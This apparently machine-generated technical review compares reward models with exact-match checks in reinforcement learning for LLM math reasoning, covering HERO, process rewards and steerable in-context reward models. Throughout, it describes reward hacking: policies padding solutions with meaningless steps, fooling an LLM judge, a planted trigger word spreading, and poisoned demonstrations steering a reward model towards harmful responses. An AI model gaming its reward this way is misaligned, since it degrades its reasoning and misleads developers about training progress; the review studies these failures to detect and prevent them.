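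The clear case of reward hacking in *DeepSeek-R1* shows that a helpfulness reward can damage reasoning as a side effect, but the reward model had never learned to judge code. The paper includes no run in which a reward model trained to recognise correct solutions replaces the rule-based check on math problems, which is the comparison that Yin and colleagues made.

The two studies don't really conflict, because they differ so much in scale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained with rule-based rewards alone, went through 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses of up to 65,536 tokens. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Each policy in the Yin study learned from about 61,000 responses of at most 3,072 tokens, and none scored above 16 percent on AIME. A near-tie after 61,000 responses is weak evidence of what would happen over five million more.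 A policy that has to learn new ways of solving problems needs a reward that stays accurate on responses unlike any the reward model was trained on.

In an older, smaller-scale study, *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models, now long outdated, on grade-school math. They compared PPO using a plain correctness reward with PPO guided by an outcome reward model. For models already fine-tuned on worked solutions, the reward model raised GSM8K accuracy from 44 to 46 percent at 7 billion parameters and left it at 51 percent at 13 billion. For models without that fine-tuning, it lowered accuracy from 32 to 29 percent at 7 billion and from 41 to 38 percent at 13 billion.

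All of these policies ended up better than the models they started from, so the study doesn't show a learned reward ruining a model's reasoning. Unlike in the Yin comparison, the outcome model seems to have supplemented the check rather than replaced it, since Havrilla and colleagues contrast their guided runs with "using only the ground truth score". Without prior fine-tuning, the guided policies were ahead early in training and fell behind later. Havrilla and colleagues suspect that a larger reward model would have narrowed the gap but doubt that it would have outperformed the check alone.

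### Why exploitation grows with training

A reward model learns from pairs of responses written by an earlier model. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) describe the usual remedies in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer can keep collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model, which is expensive. The developer can instead use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point, but this limits how much the policy can learn. Many recent recipes drop the penalty when the reward comes from rules, but dropping it with a reward model removes a safeguard against unreliable scores.

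Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, deliberately added a flaw to the reward to measure how fast exploitation can spread. They raised the reward by half a standard deviation for any response containing the word "absolutely" and trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one of which wrote out its thinking before responding. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the word.

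| Training step | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 40 | 3 | 15 |
| 70 | 19 | 96 |
| 100 | 95 | 96 |

The model without thinking showed no change for 40 steps, then adopted the word almost completely by step 100. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy already writes, so a rare trick spreads slowly at first, then faster as the policy produces more examples to reinforce. A run that shows no sign of a trick at step 40 may still develop one later. Real flaws are usually subtler than a planted word, but the same feedback applies to them.

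Ackermann and colleagues propose a way to detect some flaws from the reward's shape. Suppose two responses are nearly the same, so that their true rewards can differ by at most a small amount d. If the reward model's scores for them differ by more than some larger amount K, the model must be wrong about that pair. When a share P of the pairs that the policy writes are like this, the Bradley-Terry loss is higher than it would be with the true reward by at least

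2 · (σ(K) − σ(d))² · P

With K = 4, d = 0.5 and P = 10 percent, the excess is at least 0.026. When a policy reaches such a sharp peak in the reward, small changes in its parameters change the reward a lot, so its gradients tend to be large. The method therefore subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective to steer training towards flatter regions.

In one of the paper's runs, a small Qwen model was trained on grade-school math with rewards from a language-model judge that could see the true answers. The gradient norm (the length of the gradient) rose when the policy began fooling the judge, and true accuracy collapsed. Penalizing the gradient prevented this. The proof assumes continuous actions, whereas language models produce discrete tokens, and it does not cover regions where the reward is flat but wrong. A mild preference for longer answers changes the score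 gradually, so a steady gradient norm probably does not protect against it.

### What a reward model buys without reference answers

These results give little reason to replace a sound exact-match check with a reward model. The case for a reward model is strongest for prompts without reference answers.

Bhaskar and colleagues studied that case with about 7,500 real user requests, the first-generation Skywork reward model and GRPO. Each model wrote out its thinking before training's reward was computed, but the reward model scored only the response. They first fine-tuned each model on about 6,000 examples to teach it this format. WildBench, in the table below, compares a model's answers to real user requests with GPT-4's answers, on a scale from −100 to 100. IFEval measures how well a model obeys precise instructions such as "do not use commas".

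| Model | Stage | WildBench | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Original | −7.0 | 45.2 | 75.6 |
| | After fine-tuning | 14.3 | 40.6 | 72.3 |
| | After reward-model training | 50.4 | 45.2 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Original | 22.2 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| | After fine-tuning | 18.7 | 62.6 | 66.4 |
| | After reward-model training | 46.3 | 65.0 | 60.1 |

The chat gains are large. Bhaskar and colleagues also say that their training improves math ability, whereas earlier preference methods badly damaged it. Math did improve relative to the fine-tuned models, but compared with the original models, Llama only returned to its starting score and Qwen remained almost 10 points below its own. A Llama version that did not write out its thinking reached 50.6. Both original models had already been trained extensively after pretraining, so they may have had less hidden ability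 to draw out than the base models that gained so much from chat prompts in the Yin study.

Bhaskar and colleagues think the IFEval score dropped because a preference model does not reliably detect whether a response follows an instruction like the one about commas. A short program could check that instruction exactly, so a developer with such prompts has good reason to keep a rule-based check for them.

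A better reward model helps, though not on everything. With Skywork's second-generation model, the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.9 on WildBench, a chat benchmark. With the older and weaker ArmoRM it scored −5.9, which is lower than before reinforcement learning. But the second-generation model led to the lowest score of the three reward models on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, and chat results alone would not have shown this. The policy scored 47.7 with it, compared with 61.7 with the first generation and 54.6 with ArmoRM.

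Running a reward model adds fairly little training time when responses are short. On eight GPUs, the math run in the Yin study took 2.6 hours with the exact-match check and 3.0 hours with the reward model, about 15 percent longer. Smaller reward models may do almost as well. In the chat run, replacing the 8-billion-parameter reward model with ones of 3 and 4 billion changed MATH-500 by less than a point and slightly raised Arena-Hard, but lowered AlpacaEval by more than 7 points. Building a good reward model takes more resources than running one, and the developer may have to build another if the policy outgrows it. A developer who can use a published reward model avoids building the first one.

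### Signs that the policy is exploiting the reward

The reward curve alone isn't enough to detect exploitation, because the reward rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the reward model. The most useful sign is a learned reward that keeps rising while results on an independent test fall, as DeepSeek saw. Even a developer whose training prompts have no reference answers can set aside a few hundred other problems that have them, and run an exact-match check on those every ten steps or so. These problems should never contribute to the reward.

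The independent tests should cover skills that the prompts do not. In the Yin study, math accuracy held up in every run that used only the reward model, but MBPP coding scores fell by 2.3 to 4.2 points between the fifth and fifteenth passes through the prompts. MBPP scores rose by 0.5 points with the exact-match check on math. The drop could be an early sign of over-optimisation, but the evidence is weak because the run with a model-based verifier on web questions also lost 3.0 points.

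Changes in style are easy to count and often appear before accuracy falls. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained their Llama policies with a reward model, responses grew by about 170 words whether or not the model wrote out its thinking. The version without thinking added almost 7 bullet points per response, and the thinking version about 3. Subtler habits were more common in the thinking version, where the share of responses ending with an offer designed to keep the user talking rose by 23 percentage points, and the share in which the model praised its own response as "comprehensive" or "thorough" rose by 22. None of these changes proves exploitation, since some users want longer answers. A reader can check for exploitation by comparing high-scoring responses from early and late in the run, without seeing their scores, and judging whether the later ones are better.

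## Adding the reward model's score to the exact-match check

A developer who has reference answers can add the reward model's score to the exact-match result, so that the policy also learns from differences between responses with the same result. Some researchers have gained several points of accuracy this way, while others have gained nothing or ruined the policy. The outcome depends a lot on how far the formula lets a high score make up for a wrong answer.

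### Four formulas, one group of rollouts

In the invented group for the apples problem, the exact-match check accepted a sound solution (learned score 6) and "12 ÷ 4 = 3" (score 1). It rejected a sound solution that gave the answer as "three" (score 2) and a solution with an arithmetic error (score −2). The table shows these four rollouts' rewards under different formulas, with GRPO advantages in parentheses.

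| Formula | Sound solution | "12 ÷ 4 = 3" | "three" | Arithmetic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match alone | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Plain sum | 7 (+1.49) | 2 (−0.08) | 2 (−0.08) | −2 (−1.33) |
| Bounded shaping | 0.95 (+1.20) | 0.62 (+0.71) | −0.27 (−0.61) | −0.73 (−1.30) |
| Scores confined within each verdict | 1.05 (+1.09) | 0.95 (+0.90) | 0.05 (−0.90) | −0.05 (−1.09) |
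| Ranking of accepted responses only | 1.5 (+1.63) | 0.5 (0) | 0 (−0.82) | 0 (−0.82) |

The plain sum is verdict + λ × score, with λ = 1 here. A rejected response gets a higher total than an accepted one when its score is higher by more than 1/λ. In this group, "three" ties with "12 ÷ 4 = 3", and any larger λ would rank "three" higher. That would be an improvement, since "three" is correct, but the same formula would also promote a fluent wrong answer.

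The bounded formula comes from the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024):

r = σ(0.5 × score) + verdict − 1

Accepted responses always get a reward between 0 and 1 and rejected ones between −1 and 0, so the reward model's score cannot reverse the exact-match verdict. But it can nearly remove the gap between the two, since an accepted response with a score of −8 gets 0.018 and a rejected response with a score of 8 gets −0.018. The formula also uses the raw score, whose level is arbitrary for each prompt. If every response to a problem scores above 10, the sigmoid is almost flat, and the learned score hardly affects the rewards in a group with both accepted and rejected responses.

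Confining the scores to a narrow band around each verdict keeps accepted and rejected responses well apart. When the reward model ranks only the accepted responses, it has no influence over rejected ones, but the ranking can still have a large effect. In the table, "12 ÷ 4 = 3" loses all of its positive advantage because the group contains a better solution.

### When the extra score adds nothing, or does harm

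In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added learned scores to a correctness check and trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO. They tried an outcome reward model and a process reward model, which scores every step. The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set with greedy decoding, where the policy always picks its most probable token, and with sampling.

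| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Check alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Check + outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Check + step scores, after one epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Check + clipped step scores | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Check + differences between step scores | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Check + clipped differences | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Adding the outcome reward model's score made no difference. Gao and colleagues suspect that the score adds nothing when the true verdict is available, because it only estimates that verdict. This fits the earlier log-odds derivation. The setup also limited the score's effect, because a correct answer was worth five times as much as the highest outcome score, and PPO does not magnify small score gaps as GRPO does.

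The step scores failed for a different reason. The process reward model scores each step between 0 and 1, and the policy received the sum, so longer solutions could earn more. When asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, one trained policy went through its solution and then kept adding steps such as "Step ready" and "Step nothing". These earned 0.12 or 0.13 each, another meaningless step earned 0.20, and the whole response earned 146 points. A correct answer is worth 5 points, the same as 25 meaningless steps at 0.20 each.

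Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. Clipping picks a threshold η and sets

step reward = min(score − η, 0)

A step that scores above η gets 0 and a step that scores below it gets a negative reward, so extra steps can't raise the total. The other remedy, called Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets 0, and the one before it keeps its own score. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The rewards from the first step onward add up to 0.9, those from the second to 0.8, and those from the third to 0.3. Each of these totals equals the score of the step where it starts, so adding more steps later doesn't change it.

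With both remedies, the step scores helped a little. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, they raised greedy accuracy on MATH by an average of 0.4 points over the check alone, although it fell on one model. Sampled accuracy rose on all six, by an average of 1.2 points.

Tülu 3 had also tried a plain sum, adding a preference reward model's score to the 10 points given for a correct answer. The training used grade-school math problems from GSM8K, with six strengths of KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.1. Training on the correctness reward alone gave better GSM8K accuracy, and adding the scores made the average across all benchmarks noisier. The paper advises against using the scores. It presents this comparison only as plots, and the comparison covers a single set of fairly easy problems, so it is weak evidence about reward models built for harder mathematics.

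Later papers have tried to use step scores without weakening the check. *VeriGate* (2026) focuses on this problem because process reward models can be biased and open to reward hacking. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) replaces the step scores with the rise in the model's confidence in the correct answer after each segment of reasoning. It multiplies the rise by 1.2 and adds it to the ordinary advantage. Over a whole response, the rises sum to the total change in confidence, so filler that leaves confidence unchanged adds nothing.

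### HERO: confining the score within each verdict

Tao and colleagues designed HERO so that the learned score can separate responses with the same verdict but cannot move a response from one verdict to the other. For each prompt, they split the rollouts by verdict and rescale the scores within each part:

accepted: r = (1 − β) + 2β × (score − min) / (max − min + ε)

rejected: r = −α + 2α × (score − min) / (max − min + ε)

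Here min and max are the lowest and highest scores among that prompt's rollouts with the same verdict, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With α = β = 0.05, accepted responses get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, and rejected ones get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels.

In the mixed group above, this changes the advantages by about a tenth. If the check instead accepts all four rollouts, and their scores are 6, 5, 3 and 1, HERO gives them rewards of 1.05, 1.03, 0.99 and 0.95. GRPO's normalisation turns these into advantages of +1.17, +0.65, −0.39 and −1.43. These are as large as the advantages in a group with right and wrong answers, and making β ten times smaller would not change them. HERO therefore limits the score's influence only when the verdicts differ, and the learned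 score alone determines the update when they are all the same.

HERO also gives some prompts more weight than others. Let s be the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for a prompt, and s̄ its running average over prompts. The weight is

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) × σ(k(s − s̄))

With the settings in the main text (0.5, 2 and k = 5), a prompt with average spread gets a weight of 1.25. The weight rises to 1.89 if the spread is 0.5 above average and falls to 0.61 if it is 0.5 below. The appendix gives different settings (0.4, 3 and k = 6). Tao and colleagues regard a wide spread as a sign of a difficult, informative prompt. The weighting also reduces the influence of groups whose scores barely differ.

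HERO's final formula multiplies each reward by w, but this would have no effect under ordinary GRPO. Every reward in the group has the same weight, so w scales the rewards, their mean and their standard deviation equally and cancels in the normalisation. Anyone reproducing HERO should instead multiply the advantage by w after normalisation, which fits the name "variance-aware advantage reweighting".

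### What HERO gained, and from which problems

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, then ran GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and AceMath-7B-RM as the reward model. Each training set had 2,000 problems, with answers that were all easy to verify, all hard to verify, or half of each. Four of the six tests have easily checked answers. On the other two, HardVerify-Math and a set of about 750 textbook questions, GPT-4o compared the policy's answers with the references. For one comparison, the team replaced the rule-based check with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the verifier.

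| Training problems | Test answers | Check alone | Reward model alone | Model-based verifier | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 58.3 | 56.4 | 58.1 | 62.0 |
| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 57.1 | 54.6 | 62.5 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 47.4 | 55.1 | 55.6 | 56.8 |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.5 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to verify | 56.1 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
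| Mixed | Hard to verify | 58.9 | 54.0 | 63.3 | 64.1 |

Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned policy scored 48.2 on the easily checked tests and 47.1 on the others. HERO has the highest average in every row, and also with a second starting model, OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base.

Comparing HERO with the model-based verifier shows how much of HERO's gain a better check could supply. After training on hard-to-verify problems, HERO beats the rule by 9.4 points on the easily checked tests, but the verifier also beats the rule, by 8.2 points. With mixed training, HERO leads the verifier by only 0.8 points on both kinds of test. The most interesting result is in the top row, where HERO gains 3.7 points even though the rule works well and the verifier adds nothing. More than half of that gain comes from one benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 61.3 to 69.4 percent. On Minerva, it rose by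 only 0.5 points.

Some details make the baselines uncertain. The results table lists Verl's math_verify as the rule, but the appendix describes the Hugging Face Math-Verify library as the checker for all experiments. In the 750-response audit, these had recall of 68 and 39 percent respectively, so the choice could change the size of HERO's gain considerably. The "hard-to-verify" training problems are ones where a generated solution failed the check, so some may have ordinary answers that the model got wrong. The reward model's scores on the four easily checked tests are identical to the decimal after hard-to-verify and mixed training, which looks like a copying error.

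Training on the reward model alone could also fail badly. With hard-to-verify problems, the average learned score rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps, but MATH-500 accuracy fell from about 75 percent at step 50 to below 20 percent at step 100, and was almost zero by step 150. With easy-to-verify problems, accuracy stayed near 80 percent. The table lists 79.6 percent on MATH-500 for the reward model after hard-to-verify training, so that figure must come from an earlier checkpoint or another run.

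### Which parts of HERO mattered

Tao and colleagues also changed parts of the method while training on easy-to-verify problems. The last column of the table below shows results for HardVerify-Math alone, not the average of the two hard-to-verify tests.

| Reward | Four easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum, 10% check | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Weighted sum, 50% check | 58.7 | 61.4 |
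| Weighted sum, 90% check | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO without prompt weighting | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| HERO with a 72-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 | 71.4 |

A plain weighted sum did about as well as the check alone, which agrees with the earlier negative results. The sum with 90 percent of its weight on the check did worst on the easily checked tests, 2.4 points below the check alone. There is no obvious reason for this, so some of the smaller differences in this table may be due to chance. The larger reward model did not clearly help, even though it had been better than the smaller one at picking correct answers in best-of-N selection.

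Graded scores helped more for rejected responses than for accepted ones. Using them only for rejected responses gave 61.4 on the easily checked tests and 68.4 on HardVerify-Math. Using them only for accepted responses apparently gave 59.4 and 62.2, each just over a point above the exact-match check alone.

This makes sense for a reward model trained only on correctness labels, because the check's acceptance of a response already resolves most of the uncertainty about whether it is correct. Among rejected responses, a high score may identify a correct answer that the check failed to match, or a solution that went wrong only near the end. Tao and colleagues emphasise the value of penalising different errors differently, but their experiment can't separate this effect from that of giving credit to correct answers the check rejected. Separating the two would require labels for the rejected responses.

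A band width of 0.05 worked best for training on easy-to-verify problems, while 0.1 or 0.2 was better for mixed ones, where the exact-match check rejects more correct answers.

### Ranking only the correct responses

A developer who trusts the check's rejections can use the reward model's score only to compare accepted responses. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) did this for questions about images, where they found responses whose reasoning contradicts a correct final answer. In one example, the policy derives X = −11 but answers 10. The check gives the full reward because the reference answer is 10.

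Their method gives all the accepted rollouts for a prompt to a language model judge, gpt-oss-20b, which sorts them into tiers, with ties allowed. A rollout earns one point for each accepted rollout below it and half a point for each one it ties with. Dividing by the number of other accepted rollouts gives a score from 0 to 1. The method then subtracts the group's average score and adds the result to the exact-match reward of 1. Suppose the check accepts four rollouts, and the judge puts one first, two in the middle and one last. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their final rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. If the judge ties all four, each gets a final reward of 1, so there are no differences among them for GRPO to magnify.

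Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with this reward and several others. They tested the resulting models on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks and used a language model to check whether each answer followed from the reasoning.

| Reward | Accuracy | Correct, with reasoning that supports the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0 | 47.3 |
| Check alone | 53.6 | 47.4 |
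| Check + process reward model | 49.1 | 46.8 |
| Check + separate judge score for each rollout | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Check + ranking of accepted rollouts | 55.9 | 54.7 |

Training on the exact-match check alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but almost all of the gain came from correct answers with inconsistent reasoning, whose share rose from 1.7 to 6.2 percent. Ranking reduced that share to 1.2 percent and also raised accuracy. The way ranks were turned into rewards made little difference, as between 53.2 and 54.7 percent of answers were correct with supporting reasoning across four versions.

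Adding a bounded score can still hurt training, as the process reward model shows. Its step scores were averages between 0 and 1, so a rejected rollout could at best tie with an accepted one, but adding them eliminated nearly all of the accuracy gain. Jia and colleagues think the policy's responses had become too different from those the process reward model was trained on.

Ranking also gave steadier rewards than scoring each rollout separately. Across four repeats of the judging, the variance of a rollout's reward was 0.016 with ranking and 0.026 with separate scores. Part of this advantage may come from the rejected rollouts, whose ranking reward is always zero.

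In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same restriction to shorten solutions. Their reward model scores how concise a solution is, and the score counts only if the answer is correct. When they replaced this rule with a weighted sum, the correctness reward on their validation problems fell by 9.8 percent. The full method shortened Qwen2.5-7B's responses by a fifth compared with ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy rose from 39.3 to 42.5 percent, but the gains were on AMC-23 and the science test GPQA. Accuracy on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench fell by 2.2 and 1.5 points, so the method seems to save tokens more reliably than it improves accuracy in mathematics.

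### Extra components that did not raise accuracy

Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026), in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a more detailed reward helps on physics problems with images. Their simpler reward covered format and answer correctness. A jury of language-model calls judged correctness using the reference answer. The more detailed reward was a rubric that gave 0.50 for correctness, 0.15 for naming the right physical principle, 0.10 for the right unit, 0.15 for valid reasoning and 0.08 for format.

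Under this rubric, a wrong answer that meets every other criterion scores 0.48, almost as much as correctness alone earns. The rubric therefore behaves more like a plain sum than like HERO. It also multiplies the total by 0.6 when the response has no valid reasoning.

The rubric did not improve accuracy. On the PhyX test, Gemma 4 E2B reached 17.8 percent with the rubric and 18.3 percent with the simpler reward. Molmo2-O reached 4.9 percent with the rubric and 8.5 percent with the simpler reward, though the rubric runs varied widely. The training logs help explain why. During Molmo2's training, the share of responses with the right principle rose from 80 to 90 percent and the share with the right unit from 70 to 86 percent, but correctness hardly changed. Within a group, the principle and unit scores correlated only weakly with correctness (0.24 to 0.42). The reasoning score correlated more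 strongly, at 0.64 and 0.72 in the two models, but the same judge call produced all the scores, which probably inflates these figures.

Another of their experiments shows that an uninformative reward component can lower performance. They added a reward based on which parts of the image the model attended to, then mixed random noise into it. Molmo2's average over three benchmarks was 10.7 percent without this reward and 11.5 percent with the noise-free version. As they added more noise, the average fell to 6.6, 5.5 and then 4.8 percent.

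### Why the results differ

The type of training label alone does not explain the results. Gao and colleagues' outcome reward model and HERO's AceMath-7B-RM both learned only from correctness, but only AceMath helped. AceMath is a stronger model, with 7 billion parameters and training data from many language models, whereas Gao's was the same size as the policy. Tao and colleagues measured how often AceMath ranked an accepted rollout above a rejected one for the same prompt. The average was 79 percent and the median 92 percent, but in 13.7 percent of groups it was close to chance. A plain sum exposes the policy to the mistakes in all of those groups, whereas HERO prevents them from reversing the exact-match check's verdict.

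The check's own errors also matter, some kinds more than others. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors to the rewards for a coding task. With error rates up to 20 percent, Qwen3-8B's results stayed within about a point of those with clean rewards, although larger losses are within the confidence intervals. When errors are random, the check usually still accepts some of a group's correct rollouts, so there is little for a learned score to correct.

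However, real rules make systematic errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that studies with random errors overstate how well training tolerates a faulty check, and finds that corrections designed for random errors bring no significant improvement when the errors depend on the question. When a rule rejects every correct rollout in a group, only the learned score can favour them. HERO can do much less in a mixed group, where it raised the advantage of the correct answer "three" only from −1.00 to −0.90.

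The learned score can therefore help most, and mislead most, in groups where every response gets the same verdict. In the physics experiments, correctness alone would have given a learning signal in 28 percent of Molmo2's groups and 39 percent of Gemma's. The full rubric raised these shares to 89 and 95 percent, but accuracy did not improve, because much of the new signal came from components that carry little information about correctness. HERO's gain on easy-to-verify problems may also come largely from single-verdict groups. Comparing a run that used the learned score only in those groups with one that used it only in mixed groups would show whether it does.

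Choosing prompts more carefully can also get a signal from more groups, and it takes less compute than adding a reward model's scores. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) points out that comparing rewards after the same number of updates ignores the compute used to produce the extra scores. As an alternative, it considers predicting the policy's success on each candidate prompt with one forward pass and training on prompts where the prediction is near one half. However, this leaves out problems the policy never solves.

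## Steering a reward model with a few example preferences

An ordinary reward model's preferences are fixed once training ends. If its scores depend too much on style on math problems, the developer has to train another one, and AceMath's developers used 356,000 problems to train theirs. Developers can avoid retraining by putting preference demonstrations in the model's input, each consisting of a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. The demonstrations can change the scores without changing the weights, much as a chatbot can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.

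Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a reward model that can be steered with a few example preferences and used it to train a policy on math. The policy scored 3.4 points higher on MATH-500 than one trained with exact-match rewards, but it is less clear how much of that gain came from the example preferences.

### What the reward model reads

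For math, each demonstration pairs a correct solution, marked as chosen, with an incorrect one, marked as rejected. The response to be scored comes last. The table shows the format with an invented demonstration.

| Part of the input | Text |
|---|---|
| Example 1, prompt | A shelf holds 6 rows of 4 books. Ana takes 5 books. How many are left? |
| Example 1, chosen | 6 × 4 = 24 and 24 − 5 = 19. The answer is 19. |
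| Example 1, rejected | 6 + 4 = 10 and 10 − 5 = 5. The answer is 5. |
| Examples 2 to 8 | Seven more problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution |
| Test, prompt | The apples problem |
| Test, response | 12 − 4 = 8, 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 ÷ 3 = 3. The answer is 3. |

The input has no instruction such as "prefer correct answers", so the model has to infer the criterion from the pairs. If the eight correct solutions are also longer than the incorrect ones, the pairs are equally consistent with a preference for length, and the model may infer that instead.

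The input also doesn't include the reference answer to the apples problem. The developer needs reference answers only to label the demonstrations, so eight solved problems could be enough to score rollouts on thousands of unsolved ones. Each score takes more compute because the reward model processes 16 extra solutions, although software can cache the part of the input that all the rollouts share.

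Ordinary reward models aren't trained on inputs that include example preferences, so Hong and colleagues trained new ones on roughly 65,000 pairs from Skywork's preference data, placing 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 other pairs before each. They assumed that each source dataset reflects one consistent preference, such as WildGuard's standard for safety. That assumption is weaker for math because most of the math pairs come from Magpie, whose answers are unchecked. The new models were therefore trained on few demonstrations that separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

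### Two outputs and a Beta distribution

The method is called Variational In-Context Reward Modeling, or ICRM. An ordinary reward model returns one number for a response, whereas ICRM returns a utility u and a confidence s. For a chosen and a rejected response that follow the same demonstrations, it combines them into

μ = σ(u_chosen − u_rejected)

τ = softplus(s_chosen) + softplus(s_rejected) + 1

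where softplus(s) = log(1 + e^s), which is always positive. The first quantity, μ, is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability that a judge prefers the chosen response. The second, τ, expresses how certain the model is of that probability.

Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Let z be the chance that a judge with the demonstrated preferences picks the chosen response. ICRM's estimate is

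z ~ Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ)

This distribution has mean μ and gets narrower as τ increases. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(50, 50) both have a mean of 0.5, but the second puts about 95 percent of its probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Beta(1, 1) is uniform, so every value of z is equally likely.

### The loss and its optimum

For each training pair, ICRM minimises

loss = −E[log z] + (λ/N) · KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1))

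The first term serves the same purpose as the Bradley-Terry loss. It is the negative log probability of the judge's actual choice, averaged over the model's uncertainty about that probability. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its prior, the uniform distribution. The developer sets the penalty λ. N is the number of demonstrations, so the penalty weakens as N grows. The method allows other priors, but Hong and colleagues had no data to justify a more informative one.

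With one demonstration and λ = 0.1, three candidate distributions give these losses:

| Distribution | Mean | −E[log z] | KL | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.519 |
| Beta(11, 1) | 0.917 | 0.091 | 1.489 | 0.240 |
| Beta(100, 1) | 0.990 | 0.010 | 3.615 | 0.372 |

The first distribution is too unsure of the judge's choice, and the third pays too large a penalty for its certainty. Beta(11, 1) is the best possible. To prove this, Hong and colleagues absorb the log z term into the prior, which turns the loss into λ/N times the KL divergence from Beta(1 + N/λ, 1), plus a constant. That divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is

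τ = 2 + N/λ

μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

For λ = 0.1, the best preference probability is 11/12 ≈ 0.917 with one demonstration and 81/82 ≈ 0.988 with eight. With N demonstrations, the utility difference that produces this probability is log(1 + N/λ).

| Penalty λ | Probability, N = 1 | Utility gap, N = 1 | Probability, N = 8 | Utility gap, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.917 | 2.40 | 0.988 | 4.39 |
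| 0.5 | 0.750 | 1.10 | 0.944 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.69 | 0.900 | 2.20 |

ICRM's penalty has much the same effect as a small share of label errors, which also give the plain Bradley-Terry loss a finite optimum. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would reach the same gap of 4.39 if one label in 82 were reversed.

Hong and colleagues present the finite optimum as protection against over-optimisation. It stops the reward model from becoming ever more certain about its training pairs, but limiting the gap doesn't correct the model's mistakes on responses unlike those pairs, which are the mistakes a policy exploits when it hacks its reward.

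The formula for τ is more awkward for the method, because with eight demonstrations and λ = 0.1, the best τ is 82 for every pair, however easy the comparison and however relevant the demonstrations. Extending the proof shows that this remains true when the model can't predict which response the judge will choose. If judges prefer the first response in 70 percent of pairs that look alike to the model, the best distribution is Beta(57, 25). Its mean falls to about 0.70, but its parameters still add up to 82. In an ideal ICRM, uncertainty about a comparison would therefore appear in the utilities, while the confidence would reflect only the number of demonstrations.

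### What the demonstrations change

Reversing ICRM's demonstrations gives the clearest evidence that it follows them. SafeRLHF tests whether a reward model prefers the safer of two responses. Three ordinary reward models chose the safer one 87 to 90 percent of the time, and ICRM did so 89.4 percent of the time with 32 normal demonstrations. When Hong and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels in both the 32 demonstrations and the test, ICRM agreed with the swapped labels 88.4 percent of the time. A single demonstration had much less effect, with 68.9 percent agreement for normal labels and 54.8 percent for swapped ones. Anyone who controls the demonstrations can therefore make the reward model favour harmful responses.

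Mixed demonstrations produce intermediate preferences. Hong and colleagues varied the ratio of examples where the model should answer a harmless request to examples where it should refuse a harmful one. As the ratio changed, accuracy rose smoothly on one kind of request and fell on the other.

Mathematics responded much less. These are accuracies on RM-Bench, where guessing gets 50 percent, averaged over four random seeds:

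| Reward model | Demonstrations | Chat | Safety | Code | Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRM | 1 | 48.2 | 85.6 | 50.2 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
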